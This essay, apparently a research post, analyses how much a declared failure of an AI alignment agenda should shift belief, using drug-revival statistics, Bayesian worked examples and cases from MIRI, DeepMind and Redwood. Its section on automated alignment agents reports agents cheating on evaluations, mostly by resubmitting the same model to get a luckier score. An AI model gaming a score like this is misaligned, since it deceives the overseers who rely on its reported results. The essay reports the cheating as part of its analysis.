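| MIRI's 2017 research | Its own leaders: too slow, with the cause unknown | Nothing public | Almost 6 years | General aims only | Not revived |
| SAEs at DeepMind | The team itself: simpler methods did better | Better designs, and a positive result on steering | About 18 months; work elsewhere never stopped | Models, code, papers and a list of obstacles | Useful for discovery; original aim not vindicated |
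| Full reverse-engineering at DeepMind | The team itself: slow progress and persistent error | Continued work elsewhere | Less than a year | Published methods | Not vindicated |
| Redwood's injury classifier | The team itself: failures remained | Wider use of classifiers | About 4 years | A paper describing the method | Not revived for its original aim |

These four cases come from three groups, and two of them are closely linked. The groups were all willing to publish a disappointing result, so the cases may not resemble agendas that people dropped quietly. None has been vindicated for its original aim, but all are recent.

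## How much the rates should change belief in a declared failure

Outsiders can use rates from other fields to judge a declaration of failure, but the right rate depends on what they want to know. A researcher may want to know whether the agenda could work at all, a forecaster whether anyone will revive it, and a funder whether another attempt is worth its cost.

### Which rate answers which question

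The historical record is least informative about whether an abandoned agenda could work. The overall revival rate (1.4% for failed drugs) is only a minimum for the share of ideas that could work, and the success rate on retry (9% for failed drugs) probably overestimates that share.

The true share could be well above the floor, because companies stop many trials for reasons that have little to do with whether the drug works. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, used a language model to sort the reasons sponsors gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. Only 7.6% stopped because the drug seemed ineffective and 3.4% because of safety, while 37% stopped because they had enrolled too few patients. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that 22% of 367 terminated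 trials at German and Californian university hospitals stopped for a scientific reason. But stopping a trial doesn't necessarily mean abandoning the drug, since the sponsor can start another trial.

A forecaster who asks whether anyone will resume the work needs the retry rate, but the declaration itself may lower that rate. MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors' R&D failures?* describes research by Joshua Krieger, who found that when a competitor abandons a drug, drug companies are more likely to drop their own projects that use similar technology than those aimed at a similar market. If alignment researchers react the same way, even a mistaken declaration of failure makes a revival less likely, so the lack of a revival is weak evidence that the group was right.

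For a funder considering a proposal to restart an agenda, the closest match is the success rate on retry.

### From a declaration to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agenda works after its authors have declared it a failure. Suppose an outsider had given the agenda a 10% chance of working, and thinks that a group whose agenda doesn't work has a 95% chance of declaring failure. The outsider also has to estimate how often a group with a workable agenda would declare failure anyway. Suppose this happens half the time. Out of 1,000 such agendas, 100 are workable and 50 of those end in a declaration. The other 900 are unworkable and 855 of them end in a declaration. The chance that a declared failure is workable is therefore

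50 / (50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%

If groups give up on only a tenth of workable agendas, the chance is 10 / (10 + 855), or about 1.2%.

All of these inputs are assumed. Measuring them would require following a cohort of alignment agendas from the start, recording which ones ended in a declared failure, and finding out which of those would have worked. Nobody has done this. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions, with the 95% held fixed.

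| Chance of working before the declaration | After it, if groups give up on 10% of workable agendas | If they give up on 50% | If they give up on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 18% | 29% |

A declaration of failure from a group that gives up easily hardly changes what an outsider should believe about the agenda. The outsider's earlier opinion also matters a great deal, so two people who disagreed about an agenda before the declaration will still disagree afterwards.

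Only the likelihood ratio affects the result. The 95% may look too high because alignment groups rarely announce that they have failed, but lower rates can give the same answer. If groups declared failure on 19% of unworkable agendas and 10% of workable ones, the ratio would be the same as with 95% and 50%, and the answer would still be 5.5%.

The drug record does little to narrow the range. If an agenda has a 10% chance of being workable before its group declares failure, and a chance between the two drug rates, 1.4% and 9%, afterwards, then groups must give up on somewhere between about 12% and 85% of workable agendas. Almost any opinion about how easily researchers give up fits between those limits.

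### When a retry is worth its cost

Suppose a retry costs 1 unit and success is worth 50. If the retry succeeds with probability *p*, the expected gain is 50*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 2%. A funder would expect to gain about 1.8 units if *p* is 5.5% and to lose about 0.4 if it is 1.2%. Two funders who disagree only about how easily the group gave up could therefore make opposite decisions after reading the same declaration.

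This assumes the retry will succeed if the idea is workable, which is too generous, since a new team may also carry out a good idea badly. If the idea has a 5.5% chance of being workable, the retry is worthwhile only if the team would succeed with at least 36% of workable ideas.

A retry with a positive expected gain may still be a poor use of scarce money or people. A new agenda that needs the same resources and would be worth as much if it succeeded, but has a 10% chance of success, has an expected gain of 4 units, more than twice that of the retry. MIRI made a similar point in 2020, when it said that rescuing its 2017 research would leave less time to find better plans. But MIRI had no better plan ready, so the alternative to a rescue was a search that might find nothing.

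The value of 50 is also arbitrary. For someone who values solving alignment at a million times the cost of a retry, nearly every retry passes the test, however unpromising, and the only useful part of the calculation is the comparison with other uses of the money.

### The closest reference class

A group's declaration of failure most resembles a developer's decision to terminate its own drug, because in both cases the people who stop know the work well and usually wanted it to succeed. The failed drugs in the Cambridge study are the closest examples, although developers will have stopped work on some of them for business reasons.

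A regulator's refusal is a poor match for a declared failure, because most companies whose drugs the FDA refused had never lost faith in them. The equivalent in alignment would be a funder rejecting a proposal from researchers who carry on anyway. The 14% rate for drugs that lost a licensing partner is a better guide to MIRI's agent foundations work, which lost its sponsor but kept some of its researchers.

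Even among developers' own terminations, the reason for stopping should matter, though the best evidence for this comes from refused drugs. *Clinical and Regulatory Features of Drugs Not Initially Approved by the FDA* (Wang, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2013) covers 52 drugs and biological products, 27 of which the FDA initially turned down. The FDA later approved 62% of those with safety concerns, compared with 8% of those with efficacy concerns. In such a small sample, 8% can be only one or two products, and the larger FDA study found 31% for drugs with efficacy problems alone. In both studies, doubts about whether a drug works were harder to overcome than safety concerns.

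Sponsors also return more often to a trial when they know what to fix. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 discontinued trials in mainland China, of which 90 later restarted. Sponsors restarted 28 of the 41 trials that had stopped because of problems with the protocol (68%), compared with 62 of the other 271 (23%). These figures don't show whether the restarted trials succeeded.

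DeepMind's result for sparse autoencoders resembles an efficacy failure, because simpler methods beat them at a task the team had chosen. MIRI's 2017 research is harder to classify because MIRI's leaders didn't know why it had failed. It is more like the many discontinued drugs whose makers gave no reason.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Alignment has no agreed tests like those for drugs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and then watch what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how far it applies. That evidence can miss a lot. After its models were involved in security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

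Without a decisive test, a group will sometimes drop a workable agenda or persist with a hopeless one. Both mistakes bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so an alignment group's declaration should usually be weaker evidence of failure than a drug company's. The lack of a decisive test also makes revivals harder to trust, since a revived agenda could pass the available tests and still be wrong.

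Revived drugs often succeed at a different aim, which makes the outlook for alignment worse. The 1.4% includes only drugs approved for another indication, whereas an alignment agenda usually has to succeed at its original aim to make AI systems safer. Some changes of aim would still help. For example, sparse autoencoders can be useful for discovering what a model represents even if they are poor at detecting harmful requests. No data show whether the change of aim lowers the chance of success by more than the lack of tests raises it.

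Alignment also has few groups able to retry an abandoned agenda, whereas a shelved molecule has hundreds of possible buyers. This lowers the retry rate but doesn't affect whether the idea could work. Funders can raise that rate. ITIF recommends public funding for trials of old drugs that no longer have the exclusive rights that would attract a company, and a foundation could fund retries in alignment for the same reason.

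### How long a revival takes

The figures in the table come from the earlier sections, apart from the shortest FDA delay, which is in a report by The Hospitalist.

| Field | Time until revival | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs refused by the FDA | 47 days to 6.5 years from refusal to approval, with a median of 14 months | All 71 later approvals in one sample, mostly of drugs that nobody had abandoned |
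| Shelved drugs | 7 months to more than 10 years | Four selected cases |
| Defence projects | About 3.5 to 35 years | Four selected cases |
| Physics programmes | About 13 to 40 years | Selected cases |

Only the first row comes from a full sample, and it measures regulatory delay more than dormancy. All four rows leave out programmes that never came back, so they make revival look quicker than it is.

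After dormancy ends, the new attempt adds years to the wait. Obicetrapib won its first approval six years after its founders bought it back, and xanomeline took twelve years from the new licence to approval. The revived bootstrap took about four years to locate the three-dimensional Ising model.

These delays matter a lot to someone who expects AGI within five years and thinks alignment research will be useful only before then. If an abandoned agenda has a 5.5% chance of being workable, and a quarter of workable agendas are revived and succeed within five years, its chance of succeeding in time is about 1.4%. A funder who restarts the work immediately avoids the dormancy but not the years of research that follow. Money may not help if the agenda needs a tool that doesn't exist yet, as Polyakov's bootstrap did.

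A group that believes time is short will drop workable agendas because they are progressing too slowly, as MIRI said it had partly done. Its declaration of failure is then weaker evidence that the idea is wrong, although the short deadline also makes a retry less valuable.

### Cheap retries by AI agents

AI agents could make abandoned research much easier to retry. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a small model, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on several public tests,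 and the agent shared its findings with the others before trying again, for up to 48 hours in total.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on tests the agents had not seen. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

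An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If labour were the only cost of a retry, the break-even probability in the earlier example would fall from 2% to about 0.05%. But people still have to check the results. If checking costs half as much as the original retry, the break-even probability falls only to about 1%.

The method also requires a measurable result. A later version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to judge. Some failures have no test yet, and others may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which is too long for hundreds of quick experiments. This kind of retry would suit sparse autoencoders but not MIRI's 2017 research, which has no agreed test.

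Agents left to themselves might not choose an abandoned idea. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on one earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% belonged to a single well-known family. Somebody would have to assign the neglected ideas. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 30 runs. Each began with a human researcher's idea, which the agent had to implement faithfully before it could switch to another. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. That is mildly encouraging, but none of the ideas was an abandoned agenda, and the agents could drop them after implementing them.

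When a method is easy to retry, repeated attempts can also produce a false revival. If a worthless method has a 1% chance of looking successful by luck, 150 independent attempts have a 78% chance of at least one apparent success. Hidden tests guard against this, but Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

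Failed retries by agents should also be treated with caution. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with the same weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred failures by copies of one model are much weaker evidence against an approach than a hundred by separate teams. They also include choosing research directions among the tasks people are bad at supervising.

Automation will therefore probably raise the retry rate, but mainly for agendas with clear tests. The success rate on retry should fall, because funders will no longer have to limit themselves to the most promising ideas. That would be useful, because if competent agents retried every abandoned agenda of this kind, their success rate would approach the share of them that are workable, which no field has yet measured.

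### The case for heavy weight

The people who built an agenda know its weaknesses better than anyone and have the most reason to hope it succeeds, so if they give up on it, the evidence against it was probably strong. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer et al., 2021) makes this argument about scientists who say publicly that they have lost confidence in their own findings.

Their survey suggests that public admissions come from the more certain cases. Of 316 scientists, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of the cases they described were on public record. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough to speak up. The respondents were not a representative sample, and a single finding is much narrower than an agenda. Still, if alignment researchers behave similarly, a group that publishes a declaration usually has more than vague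 doubts. That would support the assumption behind the 1.2% figure, which is that such groups rarely give up on workable agendas.

This argument is strongest when the group has kept its research private. Outsiders can't examine MIRI's 2017 work, so its leaders' opinion is most of the evidence they have. DeepMind published its experiments on sparse autoencoders, so someone who has studied those results learns little more from the team's decision to cut back.

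### The case for light weight

A group can give up on an idea without having learned that it is wrong. MIRI, DeepMind's team and Redwood all left open whether the idea itself was at fault. An outsider who trusts these groups enough to believe their declarations should also take seriously their doubts about the cause. Given those doubts, groups may well give up on at least half of all workable agendas, which would keep the chance that an agenda declared a failure is workable at 5.5% or higher.

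The drug data give one reason not to fully trust the stated causes. A drug is more likely to succeed if genetic evidence links its target to the disease. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that this evidence was weaker for trials that stopped because the drug seemed ineffective. It was also weaker for trials whose sponsors blamed low enrolment or business reasons, but not for trials stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic. Some sponsors who blamed enrolment or business reasons had probably lost faith in the drug too. A research group that says its work was too slow may have similar doubts that it hasn't put into words.

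The case for giving little weight to a declared failure seems stronger for MIRI's 2017 research, because slow progress under a deadline is poor evidence against a theory. But retrying that research would take a lot of work, since MIRI published so little of it. The published results on sparse autoencoders are stronger evidence against the original aim, though another attempt would take very little work.
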